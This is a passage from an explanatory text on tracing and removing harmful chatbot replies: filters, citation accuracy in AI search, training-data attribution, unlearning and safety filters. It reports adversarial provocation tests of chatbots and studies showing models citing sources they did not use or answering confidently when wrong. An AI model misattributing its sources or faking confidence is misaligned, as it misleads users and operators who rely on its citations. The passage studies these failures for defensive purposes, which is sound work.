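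Making the filter stricter to close these gaps will also block more harmless text. The Alexa Prize rules required CASPR's team to filter both abuse and sensitive subjects, including finance, medicine, politics and religion, so the team compiled a long list of phrases. Because "bond" is a financial term, CASPR refused to continue the conversation when users mentioned James Bond, which frustrated them.

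To reduce false alarms, Basu and colleagues exempted phrases such as "oh my god" and "Chinese food", and had the filter treat a name such as "James Bond" as a single unit, so that "bond" no longer matched. They also trained a model to recognise factual questions, and treated all of those as harmless. This last rule could let dangerous requests through, since "How many of these tablets would kill someone?" is a factual question.

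CASPR's filter checked users' messages, so the team could find the mistake in its conversation records. If an operator ran the same list over a store of replies, it would delete every line about James Bond. The chatbot would have less to say about films, but users would see no refusal to complain about. Anyone who cleans a store should therefore read samples of both the deleted and the remaining lines.

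Extending a word list usually catches more offensive text but also causes more false alarms. In their overview of the 2018 contest, Khatri and colleagues report that adding words such as "ugly" and "devil" caused false alarms, while leaving them out let insults through. EVE's developers divided their list into blatantly offensive words, words that often occur in offensive remarks, and words that might offend a particular user. EVE would discuss the last group only with that user's permission.

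While building Tartan, Carnegie Mellon University's socialbot, Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018) tried to learn from Reddit which remarks cause trouble. In *Tartan*, they describe training a classifier on four years of comments, each with a "controversiality" score. The classifier was 80% accurate on comments set aside for testing, but it did not work well in practice because controversy depends on the audience. A remark about PlayStation can start a quarrel in a Nintendo forum without bothering anyone else. The team then limited the training data to more general forums, but still could not train an effective classifier. The labels had the same weakness as stored replies, because each one reflected how people in one forum reacted to a comment.

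### What testers can check in each design

Some checking methods work only on stored text, while others work on any chatbot. They also differ in how much we can conclude when they find nothing harmful.

| Method | Where it works | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every line | Small fixed stores | No line is objectionable by itself |
| Reading a random sample | Fixed stores of any size | An upper limit on the share of objectionable lines |
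| Searching for a word or pattern | Fixed stores of any size | That word or pattern does not occur |
| Running a moderation model on every line | Fixed stores of any size | Few lines remain of the kinds the model recognises well |
| Reading replies to test messages | All designs | An upper limit on the rate of harmful replies to similar messages |
| Inspecting the training data | Models whose data are available | The model did not learn from a particular text |

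If the system searches the live web, the first four methods cover only the pages that existed at the time of the check. Websites can change their text afterward, and new pages appear constantly. Tartan searched Twitter during conversations, so its team had to filter tweets as they arrived. The team used an extra profanity filter for tweets and made its controversy check much stricter for social media than for established news sources.

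An operator can avoid the problem by limiting searches to a fixed copy of the web or a short list of approved sites. A fixed copy goes out of date, as it did when Facebook's chatbot named Thierry Henry as the manager of a team he had already left. Approved sites can still publish mistakes, but the operator has far fewer pages to monitor.

A generative model has no stored list of replies to check in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to list. Testers have to send the model messages and judge a sample of its replies.

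The sampling arithmetic for a generative model is the same as for a store of text. If 3,000 replies to a random selection of users' messages are all harmless, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful replies to such messages is at most about 0.1%. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day could still send up to about 1,000 harmful ones a day at that rate. The result applies only to the version of the model and the rule for choosing tokens that were tested.

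Testers should also send the same message to a generative model several times, because sampling can produce a different reply each time. If a message has a 5% chance of producing a harmful reply, all ten replies from ten attempts will be harmless about 60% of the time. A simple retrieval-based system with a fixed store and ranker gives the same reply to the same conversation every time, so one attempt is enough.

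Sun and colleagues sent three chatbot families of that period messages likely to provoke harmful answers and collected ten replies to each. They then labelled the replies using their own classifiers and Detoxify. Averaged across the kinds of harm, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 13.7% for the two smaller versions of Facebook's Blender to 28.5% for the largest version of DialoGPT. Within each family, the largest version was less safe than the smallest. The test is good for comparing models, but it can't show how often the chatbots would harm ordinary users, because the researchers chose the messages to cause trouble.

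Inspecting the training data can show whether a model could have memorised a text from it, but not whether the model will produce that text. If a private address is missing from the data, the model cannot have memorised it there, though it might still produce the address by chance or find it with a search tool. If the address is present, the model may or may not repeat it. In DFRLab's test, for example, Llama 3.1 reproduced one archived propaganda article but nothing from a far larger archived collection.

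## Tracing a reply to its source

After a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its operator will want to know which text the advice came from. A retrieval-based system can log the exact record it sent. A RAG system usually shows citations, but the cited pages may not support the reply, or may support it without being its source. A generative system without retrieval has no list of sources, so investigators need separate tools to search its training data.

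### Logging a stored reply

A useful log for a retrieval-based system holds the stored record's number, its exact wording at the time, its source, and the scores of the leading candidates. If a user who asked about sleeping pills complains about the reply "Just add two more, you can't really overdo it", the operator can look up the record and find within a minute that it came from a thread about tomato plants. The log should include the wording because somebody may edit or delete the record before the complaint arrives.

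The record shows where the words came from but not why the system chose them. To investigate that choice, the operator also needs the scores and the version of the ranker that produced them. Even these show only that the plant-food line scored slightly higher than the pharmacist's line. The difference comes from the ranker's training, and tracing it there is as hard as tracing a generated sentence.

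### Citation recall and precision

A RAG system's log can list every document the model received, but not which of them a particular sentence came from. Citations are supposed to identify that source. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced the two standard measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim.

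Suppose a user asks whether raisins are bad for dogs, and an assistant replies in four sentences with links to three pages:

| Sentence in the reply | Pages cited | What those pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| "Raisins can damage a dog's kidneys." | A | The same warning |
| "Early signs include vomiting and tiredness." | A and B | A mentions only vomiting, B only tiredness |
| "Large dogs are not at risk." | C | A forum post about one Labrador that was fine |
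| "A vet can make the dog vomit if you call early enough." | None | |

The first two sentences have full support, the second because pages A and B together cover both signs. The post about one Labrador does not support a claim about all large dogs, and the last sentence has no citation. Recall is therefore

2 supported claims / 4 claims = 50%

The reply contains four citations, counting page A twice. Page A supports the first sentence fully, while A and B each support half of the second. Liu and colleagues count such partial citations only if the claim needs them, meaning that together the citations cover it and none does so alone. Precision is therefore

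(1 full + 2 partial) / 4 citations = 75%

If the second sentence also cited a page D that listed both signs, A and B would no longer count for that sentence, and precision would fall to 2 out of 5, or 40%. The rule discourages systems from adding links that contribute nothing. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but precision close to zero.

Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. The last sentence of the reply is correct but lowers recall, and Google's advice to eat rocks would have counted as supported because it was based on a real page.

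Liu and colleagues had people check replies collected in February and March 2023 from four search chatbots, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%, close to the figures in the invented example. Replies that people rated as more helpful often had less accurate citations. The researchers suspect that some systems copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but filled the replies with irrelevant sentences.

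### Finding the original article

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, for 1,600 queries in all. The tools had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

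According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, AI search tools were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites, and a licensing deal with a publisher did not guarantee a correct citation.

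These results are not comparable with citation recall. The tools the Tow Center tested were given a known text and had to find where it was published, whereas Liu and colleagues started from a claim and checked whether the linked page supported it. A link to a copied article would pass that check if the copy contained the claim, but it would still mislead anyone looking for the original publisher, who may have corrected the article since.

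### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the largest measurement so far, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions.

The researchers had a language model split the overviews into single claims and compare each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. This produced 98,020 judgements with five possible labels:

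| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

Together, the last three labels cover the 11.0% of claims that the cited pages did not support. "Omitted" means that a claim in the overview is missing from the cited pages. For example, one overview stated that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticket site that none of the cited pages mentioned. Such a claim may well be true, but the reader can't confirm it by following the links.

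Some of the 11.0% rate of unsupported claims is due to the study's method rather than the overviews. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites, which made up 14.2% of the links. If those pages supported every claim marked unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also did badly because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers read them. Two people checked 100 of the model's labels and disagreed with only two, both of which were too favorable to the overview.

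Checking each claim against every cited page is also more lenient than measuring citation recall, which checks a claim only against its own citations. In the raisin reply, a claim that links to page B but is supported only by page A would pass the test by Xu and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility and found that source quality was largely independent of whether the sources supported the claims. A model can misrepresent a government page as easily as a blog, so an operator who improves the search still has to check the replies against their sources.

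Google has described overviews as relying on "top web results", but 29.8% of the websites they cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, and only 25.0% were among the top five results. A user who reads down the results page may therefore never see the site that an overview relies on. On a scale from 0 to 1, links to the missing sites had an average credibility of 0.758, compared with 0.724 for links to sites that did appear.

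The sources also change from day to day. When the same query produced an overview on two different days, both overviews cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of cases. Tracing a false overview therefore requires a saved copy with its links, because repeating the search will almost certainly bring up a different set.

According to Google's account, as summarised by Xu and colleagues, a version of its Gemini model works with the ordinary ranking system and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. Google shows an overview when it has high confidence in the answer and expects the overview to add something to the ordinary results. Its guide for website owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, covers the choice of links, the checks on responses, and what owners can do when Google misattributes their content, which the company evidently expects to happen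 sometimes.

### Correct answers with poor citations

Two other measurements found much less support than Xu and colleagues did. The AI company Oumi examined overviews for 1,609 short factual questions from SimpleQA. About 91% of the overviews gave the right answer, 39% with full support and 52% with at least one unsupported claim. The cited sources supported 67% of individual claims. Overviews written by Gemini 3 were correct more often than those by Gemini 2, but less often trustworthy by Oumi's definition, which requires both a correct answer and full support.

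Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". The Decoder pointed out that Oumi relied on its own checking model, HallOumi, which also makes mistakes. A later study found that HallOumi is too strict, which gives the objection some support.

That study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), covered 3,611 health questions, most of them longer than a typical search. The researchers sent them to Google in September 2026 and received overviews for 96.4%. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. People who reviewed 100 of its decisions disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support where the model had not. After correcting for these disagreements, the researchers estimated the true share at 56.7%, though it could be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

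A further 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual but had no citation. Liu and colleagues would count these as failures. Adding them to the statements that HallOumi could check lowers the share with support to about 40%.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped its head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages. A reader who followed the links could at least discover that the advice had no visible source.

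By contrast, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims about health, more than for any other subject. Their figure comes from only 74 overviews for popular searches, whereas many of Agnoli and colleagues' questions described a patient's situation in detail. The two studies also used different checking models, and Google may have changed the system between April and September. We therefore can't conclude from the percentages that overviews got worse, but support seems weaker for long, complicated medical questions than for everyday ones.

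Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that the sources are out of date or disagree. Another is that Gemini answers largely from its parameters and adds matching links afterward, in which case the links would be little help in tracing the answer to its source.

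### Support without use

A citation can support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from the cited page. Suppose a model learned in training that raisins can damage a dog's kidneys, writes this from its parameters, and links to a vet's page that contains the same warning. Readers can check the claim on that page, but an operator can't use it to find out why the model made the claim.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

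To look for post-rationalization, they tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained specifically for RAG:

1. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document that had nothing to do with that citation.
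3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for the same phrase.

In cases where the phrase came up again, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, and 57% of the time if it was one the model had considered relevant but had not cited.

The 57% often quoted as the share of unfaithful citations comes from a test that the researchers set up to provoke them. The test is good evidence that the model sometimes chose citations by matching words, but it doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The model may have taken "Emperor penguin" from the right passage and then added a second citation because the words also occurred elsewhere.

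In a later study, *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) show how this matching can work in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. They asked it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation.

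Many parts of the model influenced whether it cited the document. In one of the earliest steps, the model matched the name in the question with the same name in the document. Its internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can produce the citation through a process that runs parallel to answering. If so, the model could cite a page about Uganda largely because the page mentions Uganda. They tested only one fairly small model, mostly on single-fact questions, so larger assistants may work differently.

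### Changing the date in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory. They had a model answer a question from five retrieved passages and looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false number must have used the passages, while one that gives the original number has relied on memory.

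For example, researchers changed the source passages to date the first iPhone to 1967. A model with seven billion parameters answered "June 29, 1967" and cited those passages. When the researchers changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model gave the correct year, 1977, but cited three of the altered passages. The false iPhone answer is easy to trace, but the citations for the correct film answer point to the wrong source.

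Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. Among the five Qwen models, the rate generally rose with size. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell whether an answer came from memory by checking if it has a citation.

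These rates are much lower than 57%, but they depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. It is reasonable to reject an absurd date, so the lower figure better estimates how often this model ignores a plausible source. An earlier version of the experiment also exaggerated the problem because the researchers had forgotten to change the date in the passages' titles, where models could still read the true one.

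The largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, gave a more useful reply in about a quarter of cases. It gave the date in the passages, added the date it had learned in training, and warned that the source might be wrong, so readers could tell where each date came from.

To detect answers from memory, Abbas and colleagues first tried a standard model that checks whether a passage supports a claim. A useful checker would usually find less support for an answer from memory than for one from the passages. This one did so in 45% to 55% of pairs of answers, depending on the model that wrote them, which is no better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that supports its answer.

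That explanation is plausible for ordinary use, but it cannot account for their result. They had removed the original date from every passage, so no passage agreed with an answer from memory, and a good checker should have noticed the contradiction. The test therefore measures the checker's trouble with dates as much as the difference between support and use.

Another approach is to delete a document and see whether the reply changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures influence this way, separately from whether the answer and its citations are correct. Deletion works well if only one document contains the claim. If pages A and B both warn about kidney damage, removing just one may leave the reply unchanged, even though the model used both. The same can happen if the model could have written the sentence from memory. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, methods that deleted single documents did only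 slightly better than chance.

The best method compared the model's predictions for the disputed date with and without the documents. It picked out the answer from memory in about 79% of pairs, but fewer than half of the answers it ranked as most suspicious came from memory, because such answers are rare. The method also mostly detected whether the model already knew the date. The seven-billion-parameter model still followed the altered passages in 191 of the 220 cases where it could give the original date without any documents.

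All of this concerns numbers in fairly short answers, from open models that are small by current standards. The method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which the leading companies don't provide. When the documents and the model's memory agree, as they usually do, it may also be unclear which one produced the sentence.

### Matching a reply to training text

When a model replies without retrieving documents, the only place to search for a source is its training data. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's OLMo models. This is possible because the institute publishes that data.

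The tool looks for word-for-word matches. It relies on an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so that it can find a phrase about as quickly as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. For each reply, it takes these steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the reply that occur somewhere in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The tool multiplies the frequencies of the words in each stretch and prefers those with the lowest result. Three words that each make up 1% of all text give one in a million, while three that each make up 0.01% give one in a trillion, so the second phrase is more likely to stay.
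3. Fetch some of the training documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation, and show them beside the reply.

Searching the training data for exact matches takes seconds, and it works best when a model has reproduced a long passage word for word. If a reply contained a stranger's address, the search would show which training documents included it.

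A match does not prove that the document caused the reply, because the model may have learned the phrase from many other pages or put it together from common parts. The developers warn users not to treat matches as causes or as evidence for a claim. Finding no match also proves little, because changing one word is enough to prevent a match. For "Agreed, cyclists are a plague", the tool might find a forum post with the last four words, or nothing. It could not show where the model had learned to agree with hostile comments.

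### Estimating the influence of training examples

Influence functions address the causal question that OLMoTrace leaves open. They estimate how much the probability of a reply would change if a particular training example counted slightly more or less. The obvious way to find out would be to train the model again without the example, but nobody could afford to repeat this for billions of texts. Influence functions approximate the result from the finished model:

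influence of z on y ≈ ∇log p(y | c)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇log p(z)

Here z is the training example and y is the reply. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, a list showing how much a small increase in each parameter would raise the quantity after the symbol. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrain the parameters. If similar parameter changes would make both the example and the reply more likely, the influence is positive, meaning the example made the reply more likely.

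With only one parameter, the formula is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a small increase in the parameter raises log p(y | c) at a rate of 2 and log p(z) at a rate of 0.5, and H is 10,000. The influence is

2 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.0001

One more copy of the example would make the reply about 0.01% more likely. Ten thousand similar examples would together raise the natural log of the reply's probability by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely.

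In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the larger models, the most influential texts often shared an idea with the reply but not its wording, so a search for exact matches would miss them.

The estimates have serious limits. For a model with billions of parameters, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to use a rough approximation. They also have to calculate a gradient for every training text they want to compare, and usually examine only a sample. The formula describes the effect of a small change near the finished model, so it may be badly wrong about removing 10,000 examples at once. Finally, the output only ranks the texts, and calling the highest-ranked one "the source" of the reply would be misleading if it accounts for a tiny part of the total influence.

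OLMoTrace and influence functions both need the training data, and influence functions also need the model's parameters, so someone slandered by a commercial chatbot can't use either.

### A German ruling on AI Overviews

Someone harmed by a false reply may care less about its source text than about who is responsible for it. Bonk (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, published 10 June).

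Links to sources do little to protect the subject of a false overview. The cited page may not contain the claim, in which case its publisher has nothing to correct. Even if the page contradicts the overview, readers have to open it to find out, and Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research showing that readers rarely check. When Alexa read out the penny challenge, the dangerous words were on the website it named, but Google's model writes the sentences in an overview, and Google is the only publisher of some of them.

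## Blocking and removing harmful content

In the first Alexa Prize, Amazon switched off any socialbot that gave an offensive reply until its team had fixed the problem. Ram and colleagues explain that the monitoring system notified the team, which could then switch the bot back on. At first the monitoring relied on a list of bad words, so a bot that described sex in words such as "deeper" could have stayed online.

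Switching a bot off stops its harmless replies as well as its harmful ones. This had little effect on customers in the contest, because Amazon could send them to one of up to 14 other bots. Scatter Lab had no replacement for Iruda when it suspended the bot.

### Six ways to intervene

Operators also have narrower options. The speeds in this table are rough estimates, and assume that the operator already knows about the problem.

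| Action | Speed | What it misses | Harmless content it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a record | Minutes | Copies, other records with the same claim, and what the model has learned | Almost none |
| Exclude a source | Minutes | The same claim in other sources | Everything else from that source |
| Stop certain queries | Minutes to hours | The same question in other words | Harmless questions that look similar |
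| Filter replies | A moment per reply, but longer if the filter needs new training | Harm that the filter doesn't recognise | Good replies that it flags by mistake |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Knowledge that survives or that the model can infer | Related knowledge, and sometimes unrelated knowledge |
| Shut the system down | Seconds | Nothing while it is off | Everything |

Excluding an entire source makes sense when the whole site is bad, as with a propaganda site. It would have been a poor remedy for the bot that recited Wikipedia's entry on masturbation, because excluding Wikipedia would also have removed millions of harmless entries.

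The Alexa Prize bots stopped some conversations based on the customer's query. If a customer brought up sex, the bot suggested other subjects. Such rules are quick to write, but they can miss the same request in different words, and they can easily stop a harmless conversation, as CASPR's trouble with James Bond shows.

### One reply and one claim

Once the operator of a retrieval-based system deletes the stored reply "Just add two more, you can't really overdo it", the system cannot send that record again. But the ranker then picks the next-best candidate. In the earlier example this was "Give it time, mine took about three hours", which somebody wrote about updating a tablet computer. This reply is less dangerous than the deleted one for a person with sleeping pills, but it still outranks the advice to ask a pharmacist. Operators should therefore repeat the conversation after each deletion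 to check which reply the system now sends.

A claim is harder to delete than a reply. Suppose twelve web pages recommend honey for a newborn's cough, which is dangerous because honey can cause botulism in babies. A RAG system reads the five highest-ranking pages, and all twelve rank above the best medical page. If the operator deletes the page that a user complained about, the sixth page moves up to fill the gap. After d deletions, the number of false pages among the five is

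min(5, 12 − d)

When twelve false pages rank above the medical pages and the model reads the top five results, deleting seven false pages still leaves it reading five false ones. The eighth deletion lets in one medical page, but the false claim remains in what the model reads until all twelve are deleted.

The operator could instead search for all twelve pages at once. A word search for "honey" would miss a page that recommends "a spoonful of something sweet from the hive". A search by meaning might find that page, but it would also find doctors' warnings against honey. Deleting every result would remove those warnings, which parents most need, so someone has to judge each page. New pages can also bring the claim back, as news articles did with Google's advice about glue.

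*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model still gave deleted answers when it was designed to keep facts in an outside store instead of in its parameters. The model almost never gave a deleted answer with the search turned off, but in one version of the test it still gave 13.6% of them with the search on, because similar entries remained in the store. Rewording the question made little difference.

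### Copies, and what the model already knows

Systems also make their own copies of data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the example of an old address that is copied from a record into a summary of the user's profile, and from there into a saved reply. Deleting the record leaves the address in the summary and the reply, and a backup may later restore the record.

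*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tested whether deleted information could still be recovered by planting invented secrets in the conversation histories of assistants that keep summaries of past chats. On a scale where 0 means that nobody could recover a secret, deleting only the original messages left a score of 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another. Rewriting the summaries as well lowered the scores to 0.11 and 0.10. Only the two most thorough methods reached 0. As a practical precaution, *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) describes recording which messages each summary came from. When a message is deleted, the system can then retire the summary and write a new one from the remaining messages.

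Deleting harmful content from the retrieval store, however thoroughly, does not change the model's parameters. If the model learned from hundreds of forum posts that honey soothes a baby's cough, it may still recommend honey after all twelve pages are deleted.

*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) tried to remove 100 medical questions and answers from both an assistant's memory and its model. Afterward, searches of the memory found none of them, but the model still answered 73.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, so the figure doesn't show that the model remembered the deleted items. Still, an empty search result is poor evidence that a system can no longer answer. *Agentic Unlearning* also warns that the memory and the model can pass removed information back to each other, so an operator who cleans only one may have to clean it again.

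### A model with a removable store

Developers can avoid part of this problem by not training the model on text that someone may later want to remove. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) tested this for legal reasons. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on public-domain text and permissively licensed software and discussions, and put copyrighted books, news, private emails and other risky text in a separate store.

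In the version that worked best, the system searches the store at every token. It finds places where the preceding text resembles what it has written so far, and checks which token came next there. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

p(next token) = λ × p(next token, from the model) + (1 − λ) × p(next token, from the store)

The setting λ is the model's weight in the mixture. Suppose the text so far is about a mass breakout from a wizards' prison, and λ is 0.3. The model alone gives "Azkaban" a probability of 1%, but similar passages in stored Harry Potter books give it 80%. The mixture is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 80% = 56.3%. If the operator removes the books and no other stored text suggests the word, its probability falls to 0.3%. A deleted text cannot affect later predictions, because the model never trained on it.

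Min and colleagues used perplexity to measure how much this design worsens a model's predictions. A perplexity of 12 means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on risky data.

| System | Average perplexity on eight kinds of text |
|---|---|
| SILO's model without the store | 19.0 |
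| With a stored passage added to the input, as in RAG | 16.9 |
| With the store mixed into each prediction | 12.0 |
| Pythia | 11.3 |

The mixed version closed about 91% of the gap with Pythia. It did better than Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes, but was still well behind on books (17.4 against 12.6). The average probably overstates SILO's performance, because each test used a store of the same kind of text, such as a news store for news. A single store for all kinds of text might help less.

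The larger drawback was the loss of speed. On one machine, the model processed about 1,830 tokens a second alone, but only 32 with a store of 410 million tokens mixed into its predictions. The machine had slow storage, and a less exact search was faster, so the difference could be much smaller with other setups.

To test removal, the researchers measured perplexity on each Harry Potter book with the other six in the store, and again after removing those six. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model with no store. The remaining difference came from other books. If an operator removed only the novels, quotations from them in reviews or on fan sites would remain in the store.

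SILO shows that developers can reliably remove particular texts, but it doesn't make the replies safe. Min and colleagues point out that the system can still copy a text while it is in the store. They also warn that training on so many old, out-of-copyright books may make the model more hostile to minorities.

### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Most models have already learned from text that somebody would like to remove. Training a new model without it is the cleanest solution, but it is very expensive. Unlearning tries to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model. A simple version minimises

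L = b × (loss on text to keep) − a × (loss on text to forget)

The minus sign makes training lower the probability of the unwanted text, while the first term protects the rest. The weights a and b balance these two effects. Too much weight on forgetting can ruin the model, and too little leaves the unwanted knowledge in place.

Xu, Du and colleagues describe a method that reduced an open model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology and hacking to 35.1%, where guessing would give 25%. The model kept at least 95% of its score on a general knowledge test.

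In other tests, removing unwanted knowledge also removed much of the useful knowledge. With the strongest of three methods tested in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's score on unwanted knowledge fell from 49.8% to 27.0%, but its score on useful knowledge also fell, from 50.2% to 34.4%. A gentler method preserved nearly all of the useful knowledge (48.7%) but also most of the unwanted knowledge (43.5%). Some of the removed knowledge became available again when the model had a memory of earlier sessions.

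General tests can also miss damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, studied four unlearning methods that had seemed to do little harm. They took keywords from the harmful text and wrote harmless questions around them. If a text about explosives contained the word "mix", for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. As many as 75.2% of the answers got the lowest mark for quality, though the original model could answer the questions. The figure was 98.7% for a second set of questions on broader subjects, but it is a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions, because the researchers had trained a program to search for failures and kept the worst ones. When they tried to repair the gaps in the models' knowledge, new ones appeared.

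It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual tests overestimate success because they check isolated facts. A model may no longer state a woman's address but still contain the facts that she lives above a certain bakery and where the bakery is. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some tests may instead underestimate success, because they give the model so much new information that they may teach it the removed knowledge again.

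Unlearning can make a harmful answer less likely, but an operator who must guarantee that a particular text is gone needs a design like SILO's or a new model. Both are too slow for a chatbot that is already giving dangerous advice.

### A separate filter or safer training

A filter checks each reply just before the user receives it, so it works on both retrieved and generated text. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) used the company's generative chatbot Blender to compare filters with training the chatbot itself to reply safely.

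Researchers paid people to hold 5,784 conversations with chatbots and try to provoke offensive replies. About 40% of the messages in these conversations were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. People succeeded more often when the instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing.

The filter was a classifier that checked both the user's message and Blender's reply. If it flagged either, the system responded with "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggested one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as Cheetos. To build the version with safety trained in, the researchers ran a classifier over the training conversations. Where it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a similar change of subject. Blender learned from these edited conversations to change the subject without a filter.

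Human judges rated each version's replies in 180 difficult conversations from the same collection. The last column shows how often each version changed the subject when people chatted with it normally.

| Version | Safe replies in difficult conversations | Changes of subject in normal chat |
|---|---|---|
| Blender alone | 55.0% | Not applicable |
| Safety trained in (two versions) | 75.6% and 78.3% | 0.0% and 0.5% |
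| Separate filter | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Filter also trained on the provoked conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Both approaches helped, and the filters helped more. Training the filter on provoked conversations made it catch more harm and interrupt fewer normal chats. However, the test favours this filter because it was trained on the same kind of conversation that the test used. The topic filter added little safety and caused many more interruptions. Judges enjoyed talking to most of the protected versions about as much as to Blender without protection.

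The results also depend on counting a change of subject as a safe reply. Changing the subject is reasonable after an insult, but it would be a terrible reply to someone who has just mentioned suicide. The researchers did not study replies to people who talk about harming themselves.

The researchers had much less success with a simpler method, which stopped Blender from generating any word on a list of offensive terms. A classifier still flagged 7.9% or 9.1% of its replies to Reddit comments, depending on the list, down from 10.0%, because Blender could write offensive replies using ordinary words.

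Engineers can improve a separate filter without changing the chatbot. But anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter, whereas safety training comes with the model.

Training methods have improved greatly since 2020, so the gap between the two approaches may now be smaller. In 2026, developers were still working both on separate filters, such as Iris Content Guard, and on making the assistants themselves safer.

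### Retrieving examples of safe replies

Filters and safety training usually need new training data when users discover a new way to provoke a chatbot. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, tried a quicker remedy that uses retrieval. Their system draws on 42,000 conversations in which someone responds well to an offensive or otherwise unsafe remark. For each new message, it finds the ten most similar conversations and places them before the current one as examples for the model, which then writes its own reply. After a sexist remark, for instance, the model might receive a conversation in which somebody objects to another sexist remark.

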